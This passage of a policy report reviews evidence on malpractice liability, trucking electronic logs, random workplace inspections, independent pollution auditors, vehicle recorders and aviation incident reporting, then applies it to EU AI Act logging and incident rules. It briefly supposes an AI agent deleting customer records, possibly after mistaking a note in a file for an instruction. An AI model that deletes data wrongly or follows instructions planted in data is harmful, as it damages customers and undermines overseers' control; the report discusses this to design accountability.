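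The threat of a lawsuit clearly changed what these doctors did, which makes it harder to argue that doctors ignore liability because they have insurance. It also shows that doctors can change their behaviour without making patients safer. The change fits the worry, raised by the mock-juror studies of radiologists, that doctors will order extra tests to avoid blame.

### Five states that capped damages

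Other researchers have found that weaker liability does make care less safe. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. They measured safety with Patient Safety Indicators, which a US government health agency developed to count hospital complications and other adverse events that better care might have prevented.

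In their working paper, Zabinski and Black compared the five states that adopted caps with 26 that did not in the same period. Engstrom reports that adverse events rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps. Deaths did not rise noticeably. The published article also reports increases in certain non-fatal events.

The harm also appeared gradually, so a study that covered only the first year or two after a cap could easily have missed it. Because Zabinski and Black counted non-fatal events, their results don't necessarily conflict with the many studies that found no effect on deaths. A patient who gets a preventable infection and recovers would not appear in a count of deaths.

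Medical Xpress (2022) quotes University of California, Los Angeles researcher Needleman as saying that the best available research links caps to a 16% increase in adverse events. Needleman's report argues for reforming California's cap, so it is not neutral.

These results should be read cautiously because the indicators come from hospital billing records, which miss many events. Zabinski and Black also admit that some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the rise, and with only five states this is hard to rule out. It is unclear, too, why insured doctors would become so much less careful when they had so little to lose financially even before liability changed.

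Changes in record-keeping could also help explain the rise. Many experts believe that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to hide mistakes. If caps reduced that fear, hospitals might have recorded more complications even though patients were no worse off. It is unclear how much this affects billing records, but the rise was consistent across indicators and states, so a quirk in how one type of complication was recorded is unlikely to explain it.

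Hospitals' behavior may explain the decline in care better than individual doctors' behavior. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes Schwartz's interviews with hospital risk managers, who use malpractice claims to find problems in their hospitals. Claims are often misleading, and the managers may overestimate how useful they are. But if a cap leads to fewer claims, a hospital loses some of this information and may have less reason to pay for safety improvements. Care would then get worse slowly, as Zabinski and Black found.

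### Changing what the law expects

A damages cap reduces the penalty for negligence without changing what counts as negligent. In a later draft of *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2015) compare this to cutting the fine for speeding without changing the speed limit. They argue that researchers have focused too much on the penalty.

American courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession largely sets its own legal standard. Suppose a precaution takes $100 worth of a doctor's time and trouble and is worth $150 to the patient, but doctors believe it is worth only $80. Doctors who weigh the patient's benefit against their own effort will all skip it. Because skipping it is then customary, a patient harmed as a result can't win a lawsuit, and the doctor owes nothing whether or not the law caps damages at $250,000.

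Now suppose the law requires the precaution. A doctor still thinks skipping it saves $20 overall, but might have to pay the patient $150. Taking the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of having to pay is above about 13%. The rule has changed the doctor's calculation without increasing the damages for a negligent injury.

Frakes and Jena found a real change of this kind. States used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area, but most later adopted a national standard. About 14 states switched between 1979 and 2005. Where care had been worse than the national average, the new rule demanded better care. Where it had been better, the rule arguably permitted doctors to do less. These were the estimated effects in the 2014 paper's simplest models, where a minus sign means fewer bad outcomes:

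| Outcome | Cap on damages | National standard, state initially worse | National standard, state initially better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of childbirth | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

Caps on damages had hardly any effect, but care improved, sometimes dramatically, when the law began to require a higher standard. The paper reports changes in deaths and hospital stays on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls, so the 47.4% fall is about 38% in ordinary terms, still a very large improvement. In states where care was already better, doctors mostly did not provide worse care when the legal standard was lowered. The 5.2% increase in deaths happened largely before the law changed,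 though the 11% increase in childbirth complications is harder to dismiss.

States that started out badly might have improved anyway, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that they were already catching up in the years before each change. However, the evidence comes from only about 14 states, and the estimated fall in injuries to mothers changed from 12.6% in the 2014 draft to about 40% in the 2015 draft, which used a different statistical model. In the published article, Frakes and Jena (2016) say more cautiously that treatment quality "may improve" when legal standards rise.

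Fear of damages may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the example, damages would deter a doctor only if the doctor saw at least a 13% chance of paying, but fewer than 2% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. The new standard might instead have taught doctors that colleagues elsewhere had better methods. This would also explain why doctors in the better states didn't get worse, since a change in the law would not make them forget what they knew. Frakes and Jena consider this explanation plausible but say it needs more research. If it is right, some of the improvement came from information rather than deterrence.

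Their results for caps are hard to reconcile with those of Zabinski and Black. In the simplest models, the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 7% in any of the four outcomes, below Zabinski and Black's 10% to 15%. However, the outcomes were different, and the data end in 2005, before caps could have had much effect in the five states Zabinski and Black studied. But most caps date from the 1980s, so any slow decline in care after them had plenty of time to appear. Caps may well cause some additional non-fatal harm, but the evidence doesn't support a large general effect on care.

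### The evidence by 2026

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform in January 2026. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce malpractice risk, medical services and spending, and that caps attract more doctors to a state without making patients' outcomes worse. The evidence on diagnostic tests and childbirth is too mixed to show whether caps reduce those services.

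Besides Zabinski and Black's results, the exceptions in the review include a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps, and another that found more complications in childbirth. Surprisingly, caps increased spending in one part of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits might become more willing to try treatments with uncertain benefits, some of which are expensive.

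Joint and several liability lets a patient collect the full award from any one of several defendants. Some states limited this, for example by protecting defendants who bore only a small part of the fault. Of nine findings on childbirth, six showed better outcomes after these limits and three showed no effect. Perhaps doctors are more careful when they can't rely on a richer defendant, such as a hospital, to pay for their mistakes. If so, making someone else pay the victim in full can give the person best able to prevent the harm less reason to do so.

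The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in limiting malpractice awards, though Courtemanche and Garuccio say the views are their own. They also acknowledge that few of the studies corrected for a recently discovered bias that can arise when states change their laws at different times, and that many estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from none. The review also did not count what malpractice victims lose when a cap reduces their compensation, which could make a cap unfair to them even if it left safety unchanged.

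### What carries over to AI

The weak effects found in medicine don't show that liability would fail to influence AI developers. The medical evidence comes mostly from insured individuals, while developers are often large companies that might have to pay damages themselves. Doctors also meet their patients and usually want them to recover, so liability may add little to the care they would take anyway. It could add more at a company whose managers never meet the people their product might harm and face pressure to release it quickly.

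Sage and Underhill want medicine to shift liability towards hospitals because they think that most medical errors have organisational causes and that this would probably do more for safety than threatening individual doctors. If an AI agent deleted customer records, the equivalent would be suing the deployer rather than the clerk who approved the deletion. But most of the research they discuss concerns the older system of suing individual doctors, so it provides little direct evidence on how well organisational liability works. A small deployer whose insurance costs the same however careful it is would still have much the same incentives as an insured doctor.

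AI hazards are also less familiar. Doctors know from long experience which complications follow an operation, and hospitals can count them. A company using a new AI agent may not know how it typically fails, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company less guidance about which precautions to take. It might add warnings and approval steps that look good in court but catch few errors, much as doctors order extra tests. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether liability had made the agents safer. Zabinski and Black needed hospital records from 31 states to detect a rise of 10% to 15%, and few companies count their AI agents' mistakes in a way that allows comparison.

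The legal standard may matter most. If courts judge an AI developer only by what other developers do, the whole industry could skip a useful precaution and nobody would be negligent. Raising damages would then achieve little, as in the example of the $100 precaution. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that a court or legislature could do more by stating which precautions it expects, such as backing up records before an agent deletes any.

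However, states that adopted a national standard asked doctors to do what doctors elsewhere already did. Backups are similar because engineers know how to make them and many companies already do. No developer yet has a reliable way to stop a language model from ever giving harmful advice, so a court that required one could not point to a developer that already does it. Strict liability could still give developers a reason to look for a method, or to keep the model out of uses where bad advice is dangerous.

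## What records, inspections and reporting schemes did in other industries

A malpractice suit begins after a patient has been hurt. Governments and companies also try to catch dangerous conduct earlier, by recording what people do, sending inspectors or asking staff to report near misses. Researchers have studied such schemes in trucking, factories and aviation. In the best studies, they measured crashes, injuries or pollution as well as rule violations.

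### Electronic logs for truck drivers

American law limits how long truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration replaced the logbooks with electronic devices through a 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*. The Department of Transportation predicted that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017, and penalties became stricter on 1 April 2018.

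As designed, this is a strong accountability scheme. The records are hard to alter and identify the driver, and officials check them during millions of roadside inspections a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) examined the rule's effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. According to a University of Arkansas summary, they used four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule hardly affected them. The study used eight of these companies as its comparison group.

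Truck drivers broke the limits on their hours much less often after the electronic logging rule took effect. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the rule to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. Crashes did not show a similar decline. They averaged 1,717 a week before the rule, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops, ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents, Unsafe Driving Behavior, Says Report*.

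The national total is a poor test of the forecast, however. Preventing 1,844 crashes a year means preventing about 35 a week, which is only 2% of 1,717. Bad weather or a busy month for freight could easily hide a change that small. It is more informative to compare companies of different sizes, because the smallest ones had to change the most. The three researchers did this in an article for MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* These are the changes from the first eight months of 2017 to the same months of 2018:

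| Type of carrier | Weekly crashes | Weekly unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent driver with one truck | +11.6% | +43.4% |
| Two to six trucks | Similar rise | +18.6% |
| Large carriers | Slight fall, not statistically significant | +6.5% |

Over the same period, the share of inspections in which an independent driver had deliberately broken the hours rules fell from 10.6% to 6.0%. The drivers whose compliance improved the most also had the largest increase in speeding, tailgating and similar offences. The raw figures may exaggerate that increase, since the number of small carriers could have grown. When the researchers allowed for freight volumes, new registrations and the number of inspections, they still found no drop in small carriers' crashes relative to large carriers', and some signs of an increase. The University of Arkansas summary gives a smaller rise in unsafe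 driving, 26%, for carriers with one truck.

This is probably because most of these drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, but wrote down 11 hours. If a device now enforces the 11-hour limit, the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to earn the same. The device records the hours, but nobody uses it to fine the driver for speeding. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people commit less of a monitored offence and more of another. This is especially unfortunate because research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

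CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* describes an analyst who disputes that speeding rose. The analyst compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. The analyst thinks drivers slowed down because companies often bought logging devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office. But the analyst's comparison sets autumn and winter against spring and summer, while Scott and colleagues compared the same months in different years and had a comparison group. The explanation might still be right for large fleets, though an independent driver with one truck has no office to receive those reports.

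FreightWaves reports in *DOT* that the Department of Transportation later told Congress it could not separate the rule's effect on safety from the effects of the pandemic, revised limits on hours and a new drug-testing database. The department could show only that violations of the hours rules had fallen.

Regulators could reduce this kind of displacement by making it easier to comply honestly or by making it physically harder to speed. To make compliance easier, Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible hours for small carriers, whose drivers often lose time waiting to load. By May 2026 the government had begun to explore this approach, and FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) announces two pilot programmes that give drivers more control over their schedules. The same document announces the withdrawal of a proposal to fit heavy vehicles with speed limiters, on the grounds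 that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. The agency also kept an exemption from electronic logging for trucks built before 2000, which gives anyone who wants to avoid the devices a reason to drive an old truck.

### Random inspections in California

Roadside inspectors mostly checked whether truckers followed particular rules, while a workplace inspector can examine a whole site, including hazards the employer has never recorded.

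It is hard to tell whether such inspections work. Inspectors usually go where accidents have happened, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which can make a useless inspection look effective. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems by inspecting some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries.

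Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The margins of error are wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, after converting the paper's intervals from what seems to be a logarithmic scale. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

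Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the reduction in injuries lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. He said they counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers must keep because inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order employers to fill them. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even if actual injuries fall. In the late 1980s, the government fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled as factories kept fuller records.

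An inspector can notice an unguarded blade before it cuts anyone, explain the hazard and order the owner to fit a guard, whereas an injury log only lists people who have already been hurt. Levine thinks the improvement after inspections could have come from fixing violations, from information the inspectors provided, or from greater awareness of safety. The study can't separate these explanations, and only fixing violations depends much on the threat of a penalty.

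Information may have mattered. By Levine's estimate, the average inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. A firm that knew it could save close to that much should have made the changes without an inspector. But most of the estimate comes from an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production. The direct saving in compensation costs was only about $6,600 a year.

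The study is a little weaker than a true randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list Cal/OSHA randomly sampled from, so they built their own comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons the U.S. Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

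The study measures what happened at firms after an inspector came, not deterrence in the usual sense. Other firms may also have become safer because they feared a visit. If so, the comparison group improved too, and the programme's total effect was larger than 9.4%.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Governments rarely have enough inspectors, so they often let private auditors inspect firms. The firm usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, which gives auditors a reason to find none.

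In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an audit every year. The rules included many safeguards: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed a false report. Yet a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, far less than the measurements cost, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

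Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They chose each factory's auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
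- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to those of the engineers.

The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the factories, while the engineers found such readings at 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it shows compliance without looking too good to be true.

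The new system made auditors report much more honestly. Under the old system, about 29% of all readings falsely showed that a factory was within a limit. The new one cut this by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where they didn't depend on the factory for their fee. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

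Factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The volume of waste water did not change, so factories had not simply diluted it to lower their readings, and the rivers received less pollution.

However, the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. When its inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in under 10% of cases, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When they found more than ten times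 the limit, it did so in over 70%. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few very high readings at factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings makes the reduction about half as large, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell which one had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when they began paying auditors a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors had received higher fees but nobody had checked their work, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. Auditors would also still have benefited from a reputation for leniency if factories had kept choosing them, even with the engineers checking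 readings.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. It ran for only two years, and given longer, factories might have found ways to bribe the engineers too. Even so, the evidence is unusually good because it covers every step from the auditor's incentives to the pollution in the water. It also suggests that the certificates and rotation rules that regulators often rely on do little if the auditor still needs to please the client. An AI developer that selects and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

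### Recorders in company vehicles

Some devices record how a person drives, which is closer to what causes crashes than the working hours that truckers' logging devices record. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) reports the best-known early trial, which covered 840 vehicles from a wide range of company fleets, 270 of them with a recorder. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years, and Wouters and Bos estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%.

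The recorders let employers confront drivers with what they had done, and drivers who expect this may be more careful. But the 20% figure is uncertain. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), a summary by SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute that ran the trial, says that the small sample made the margins of error rather wide. The fleet owners had also volunteered and paid for their own recorders, so they probably cared about safety and may have been making other improvements at the same time. The researchers matched each fleet with similar ones and compared accidents before and after, which removes lasting differences between fleets but not the effect of other improvements that began along with the recorders.

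Much of this research is hard to interpret because the firms studied had volunteered. Levine describes a federal programme whose members have far fewer injuries than other firms in their industries, but points out that a firm must have a low injury rate to join or stay in it. Similar selection may have made electronic logs look promising. In 2014, researchers at Virginia Tech concluded that the logs would reduce truck crashes, but the law did not yet require the devices, so companies that used them had presumably chosen to. Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Refutes Recent Electronic Logging Device Study* (2014) reports a different objection from an association of independent drivers, which complained that the study had counted every type of crash except those the logs were meant to prevent.

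Researchers have since run trials to find out what makes driving recorders work. For *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2016), Bell, Taylor and colleagues put cameras in 315 trucks at two companies. The cameras saved a short video whenever a truck braked or swerved sharply. In one period, drivers in the test group got only a warning light that flashed after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, their supervisors also watched the videos with them and coached them on safer driving. Drivers in the control group got neither. CDC slides on a trial with the same stages show that the control trucks also had working recorders, so the comparison shows the effect of adding feedback to recording.

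Warning lights alone did not produce a clear improvement over the control group, though the result was too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit. Adding coaching clearly helped, and with both, the odds of seriously risky driving were 48% lower than in the control group. The timing of the coaching also seems to matter. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) describes further research at Virginia Tech in which coaching worked better within a week of the incident.

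These results cover only risky driving. The company that supplied the cameras also rated the videos, but it would not rate collisions because it was worried about liability, so Bell and colleagues left collisions, the most important safety outcome, out of their analysis. They mention an earlier pilot project in which recorders and coaching were associated with an 86% fall in crash costs. The pilot had only 37 vehicles and no control group, and it did not report whether the vehicles were driven as much as before.

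Drivers can also learn to avoid detection without giving up unsafe habits. Bell and colleagues explain that drivers learn to "drive softer", braking and turning gently enough that the camera doesn't save a video, and may go on using their phones. The researchers chose a very sensitive trigger, which makes this harder but not impossible, so some of the 48% improvement may come from drivers getting better at not triggering the camera. In another study they cite, ambulance drivers had sensors in their seat belts, and some may have fastened the belts behind their backs.

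A camera that records a driver texting gives a supervisor more useful information than a log of hours. But the supervisor has to take the time to watch the video and talk to the driver, and cameras also put workers under closer surveillance. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the government's logging rule became the basis for much broader monitoring by trucking companies, because devices that log hours usually come with other features. More monitoring of this kind might reduce speeding, but many drivers would reasonably resent it.

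### Giving up punishment to get information

Workers know a great deal that recorders and inspectors miss. A pilot who misreads an altitude on a confusing chart and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who finds out. If the pilot expects to be punished for reporting it, nobody else will learn that the chart was confusing.

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) credits the crash with prompting the first American reporting system.

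The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report things that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because people are more willing to report mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

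Denmark offers a clearer test of whether protection increases reporting, because it removed protection and then restored it. In 1997, a freedom-of-information request forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen, a director at the authority. In 2001, Parliament unanimously changed the law to restore protection.

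*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes a new Danish law that requires staff to report safety problems. Prosecutors can't use a report against the person who sent it, and the aviation authority may not disclose reports to the press or the public. Breaking this confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The system covers problems that did not lead to an accident or a serious incident. Reporters lose their immunity if they wait more than 72 hours, or if the case involves sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs.

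Reports on flight operations rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Nearly a quarter of them, about 870, came from air traffic control, including many of a kind that staff had not previously reported. The authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year in 2007.

Experience in the Netherlands also suggests that the threat of punishment discourages reporting. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because air traffic controllers had let a tow truck pull another plane across the runway. Moxon reports that prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The case still cut incident reports by 50%, according to Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation. A Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal believed that for every incident a controller reported, probably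 more than ten went unreported.

It is much harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. Christensen's best example concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Early reports revealed many such cases, so in autumn 2002 the authority started a campaign aimed at pilots, flying clubs and others. Further analysis showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout. These were the reported incursions by Danish private aircraft:

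| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The rise in 2003 may mean only that the campaign made pilots report more. The later fall is more encouraging, especially because total reports stayed high, so pilots had not simply stopped reporting. But the numbers are small and cover incursions rather than crashes, there is no comparison group, and training flights could have moved elsewhere.

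No study seems to have shown that the American or Danish system reduced accidents. This may be impossible to show, because airline crashes are very rare and many other things have made flying safer over the same decades. Counting reports doesn't help, because the number may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people report more honestly. The systems have probably prevented some accidents, since accidents often repeat earlier near misses, but nobody knows how many.

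### Does immunity protect negligence?

One objection to these reporting schemes is that a careless pilot can escape a penalty by filing a report, which in Denmark the public can't read. Some pilots file mainly to protect themselves. If deterrence works at all, promising not to punish people should make them somewhat less careful.

Neither the Danish nor the American reporting system protects people who cause an accident, and the American five-year rule stops a pilot from using that system's protection repeatedly. EU Regulation 376/2014 now tries to define the limits of protection through a principle called "just culture". It protects staff who make honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or deliberate violations. The Danish authority now handles reports under this regulation, according to its page *Reporting of occurrence*.

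Immunity lets some negligent people escape punishment, but most of them would escape it without immunity too, because nobody would know what they had done. If the Eurocontrol official was right, controllers reported fewer than one incident in eleven. Punishing those who had reported would have penalised honesty more than carelessness, and the next controller would have kept quiet. Offering immunity in exchange for reports makes sense when the authority has no other way to learn about the mistake, but much less sense when a reliable recorder has already captured everything, because the authority gives up a penalty and gets little in return.

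The argument also depends on what the person reporting could lose. Pilots could die in the crashes they fail to prevent, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without fines. A manager who reports a dangerous product from a safe office has less at stake. Extending immunity from individual workers to companies would be riskier still, since a company could report a hazard, escape the penalty and keep profiting from the hazard.

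These systems also lose part of what distinguishes accountability from transparency, because the pilot has to explain what happened but the explanation has no consequences for the pilot. The airline or airport remains accountable for what it does with the information. In Denmark, staff are also accountable for whether they report, because failing to report is an offence. Punishing this seems sensible, since people can always choose to report a mistake, even one they couldn't have avoided.

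### Why some schemes reduced harm

The trucking rule and the Gujarat reform both produced much more honest records, but only the Gujarat reform clearly reduced harm. The difference lies mainly in what people measured. It can't be independence, because truckers' roadside inspectors didn't work for the trucking companies either. Gujarat's auditors measured the harm itself, pollution. Polluting less was the most direct way to improve an honest reading, although a factory could still have diluted its waste water, or run more cleanly on the day of an audit, since it knew the date in advance. The trucks' logging devices measured drivers' hours. Long hours are only one cause of crashes, and drivers could make up for lost hours by doing something more dangerous.

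When nobody can measure the harm directly, the next best option is a broader check. An inspector in California could respond to any hazard on the site, so an employer gained little by moving the danger from one machine to another. A camera that films a driver's hands checks more than a log of hours does, though drivers can still avoid triggering it.

Somebody also has to act on what records, inspections and reports show. The same kind of camera improved safety much more when a supervisor discussed the videos with the driver. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were those the regulator was likely to close or disconnect. Factories slightly over the limit hardly changed, although their audits were equally honest. Denmark's reports would have achieved little if the authority had not used them to find the airport with the confusing layout.

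The cost of complying also matters. An employer can fit a guard to a blade and carry on working, but an independent driver who obeyed both the hours rules and the speed limit might lose part of the week's income. A speeding fine was small by comparison, and unlikely.

Even the successful schemes left most of the harm in place. Random inspections prevented roughly one injury in ten, and vehicle recorders perhaps one accident in five. These figures measure the effect of adding one more check in industries that already had laws, insurers and courts, not the total effect of accountability. Still, a good safety guarantee would prevent a much larger share of the harm it covers. For example, a guard that completely covers a blade prevents nearly every cut from that blade, even if nobody keeps records.

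## What logging, audit and liability rules for AI have achieved so far

Governments now require some AI companies to keep records, commission audits or report accidents, much as they do with truckers, factories and airlines. Most of these rules are too new to have prevented much harm, and the European Union has postponed some of the most important ones. Researchers have usually checked whether companies obey the rules, less often whether they corrected their systems, and hardly ever whether fewer people got hurt.

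### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include software that selects job applicants or assesses people for loans, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act calls a developer that puts a system on the market the system's "provider".

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs should help people notice when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and Article 26 gives deployers the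 same duty. Six months may be too short, because if an AI agent deletes an inactive customer's records, the deployer may discard the log before anybody notices the deletion.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. These duties go further than logging because they require the provider to act on what the records contain.

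| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs, monitor the system, report dangers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents | August 2026 |

The first three duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them just before the deadline. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that companies still had no technical standards to follow. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one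 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The new regulation also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would produce better logs. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

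The postponement does not apply to Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to one chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. Read literally, it seems to release every high-risk system now on sale from Article 73, which would leave hardly anyone with a duty to report. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

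### What a log entry leaves out

The Act does not specify which data most systems have to log. *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that this depends on the system's purpose and the provider's assessment of its risks. For the retailer's agent that merges duplicate customer accounts, a minimal entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:03:22 |
| Agent and model | Accounts agent, model version 2.1 |
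| Instruction | Merge duplicate customer accounts |
| Data read | Accounts 1182 and 7745 |
| Action | Delete account 7745 |
| Permission | Delete accounts, granted by an engineer on 9 January |
| Result | Account deleted |

An investigator could use this entry to find out which model deleted the account and who had allowed it to, but not why the model treated the two accounts as duplicates. The customers may have had the same name, or the model may have mistaken part of a note in one of the files for an instruction.

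It also leaves out most of what the people involved were doing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with the Act, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. If a clerk had approved the deletion, for example, the log might contain the clerk's name and the time. An investigator would also want to know whether the clerk had opened both files and how many other deletions were waiting.

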